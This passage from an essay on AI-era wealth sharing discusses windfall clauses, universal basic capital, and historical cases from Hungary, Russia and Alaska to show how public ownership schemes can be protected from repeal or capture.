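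That tax would build a stake quickly, but it would take a growing share of each company from its investors. Korinek and Lockwood favor public ownership partly because it can avoid discouraging investment. This advantage disappears if investors expect the government to keep taking shares without paying for them.

### What companies and governments have promised

Under a windfall clause, a company commits in advance to sharing exceptionally high profits. The clause costs the company nothing unless it earns such profits, so it should be easier to agree to now than later.

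Suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion, the promise takes effect at $1.2 trillion of yearly profit. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at its latest quarterly pace, so it would owe nothing. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $160 billion, or about $20 for each person in the world.

A company's voluntary promise to share its profits is weak if no one outside the company can enforce it. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap, and the nonprofit received about 26% of the company instead. That stake may be worth more to the public than the cap, but the public had no vote on the exchange. A windfall clause would be stronger as a contract with a government or a fund that could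 sue to enforce it.

Universal basic capital gives everyone assets instead of regular payments. Who owns the assets matters because profits normally go to people in proportion to their existing wealth. In Bayraktar's model, the return that households get on their wealth is

R = r + θ × Π ÷ K,

where r is the ordinary return on capital, Π is the rent from automation, K is total capital and θ is the share of the rent that goes to domestic owners. If the rent is 10, capital is 100 and θ is 50%, automation adds 5 percentage points to everyone's return. A household with $500,000 gains $25,000 a year, while one with $5,000 gains $250. Keeping AI profits inside a country therefore does little for people who own almost nothing.

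Governments have begun to give people capital, but in very small amounts. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. If the money grows by 7% a year, each child will have about $3,400 at 18. Withdrawing 4% of that would provide about $135 a year, before adjusting for inflation.

AI companies have proposed larger schemes. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas for a fast transition. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. Neither proposal commits the company to give up a specific share of its own equity.

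### Whether owners could defend what they own

Property rights protect citizens only as well as the courts enforce them. In late 2010 Hungary's parliament restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on budgets and taxes. Weeks later, the government told about three million people with private pension accounts to move them to the state or lose their right to build up a state pension. Nearly all of them moved their accounts, and the state took over savings worth about 10% of national income. A government with a large majority was able to take the savings without formally confiscating them, even though individual ownership had made them look safer than a benefit.

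Owning shares also gives people little control over companies. Small investors in the United States cast only about 30% of their votes, and some founders can outvote everyone else, as Anthropic's can on most matters. The public could own most of a founder-controlled company without being able to direct it.

Selling shares puts less pressure on a company than withholding labor does, because somebody else buys the shares and the company carries on as before. Wealthy people have leverage because they can move their money abroad or refuse to fund new projects, but citizens with small holdings in a national fund can't do either. Ownership mainly gives them an income that the government doesn't have to approve every year, which makes it easier to strike, protest or hire a lawyer.

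Many people, especially poor people, may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers quickly and cheaply because they needed the money or didn't trust the scheme, and managers and wealthy investors gained control of much of the economy.

A ban on selling shares can keep ownership from passing to outsiders. In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving them land, money and shares in new Native-owned corporations. It banned sales of the shares for twenty years. As the deadline approached, many shareholders feared losing the corporations to outsiders, so in 1987 Congress extended the ban for each corporation unless its shareholders voted to lift it. The corporations remain Native-owned. The ban also stops shareholders from moving their money out of a badly run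 company, but it protects future generations as well as the first owners.

### What makes a scheme harder to repeal

Alaska's experience suggests that the most important protection is to take the payment out of the yearly budget. If the constitution had protected the dividend as well as the fund's principal, the governor couldn't have halved it with a veto. The payment shouldn't be a fixed amount, though, because a fund that has to pay each person $3,650 in a bad year may have to sell assets that would have funded later payments. A fixed percentage of the fund's average value would be easier to keep paying.

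Other features make repeal more costly for politicians:

- Nearly everyone receives the same payment, including people rich enough to hire lobbyists.
- The payment is regular and visible, and people know which law it comes from.
- People have accounts in their own names and regular statements that show what they own.
- Recipients elect some of the fund's managers and have an organization that can campaign and sue for them.
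- The state has other revenue, so cutting the payment isn't the easiest way to fund schools and hospitals.

These features can conflict. According to the Wilson Center's *Congress and the Politics of Aging*, Congressman Earl Pomeroy argued that the promise of a defined benefit was key to Social Security's survival, and opposed replacing part of it with private accounts. People with separate accounts might care mainly about their own balances and be less willing to defend everyone else's. An equal share in a common fund, held in each person's name, might give people both a legal claim and a reason to act together. The experiments in Uganda suggest that telling people exactly how much is theirs would help.

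In a democracy with independent courts, such a scheme could plausibly outlast the need for workers. In an autocracy, the ruler could ignore the constitution, empty the accounts and ban the recipients' organization. Rights to computing power that the ruler couldn't override would be the best protection there, but a ruler has little reason to grant them unless citizens can still force the ruler to.
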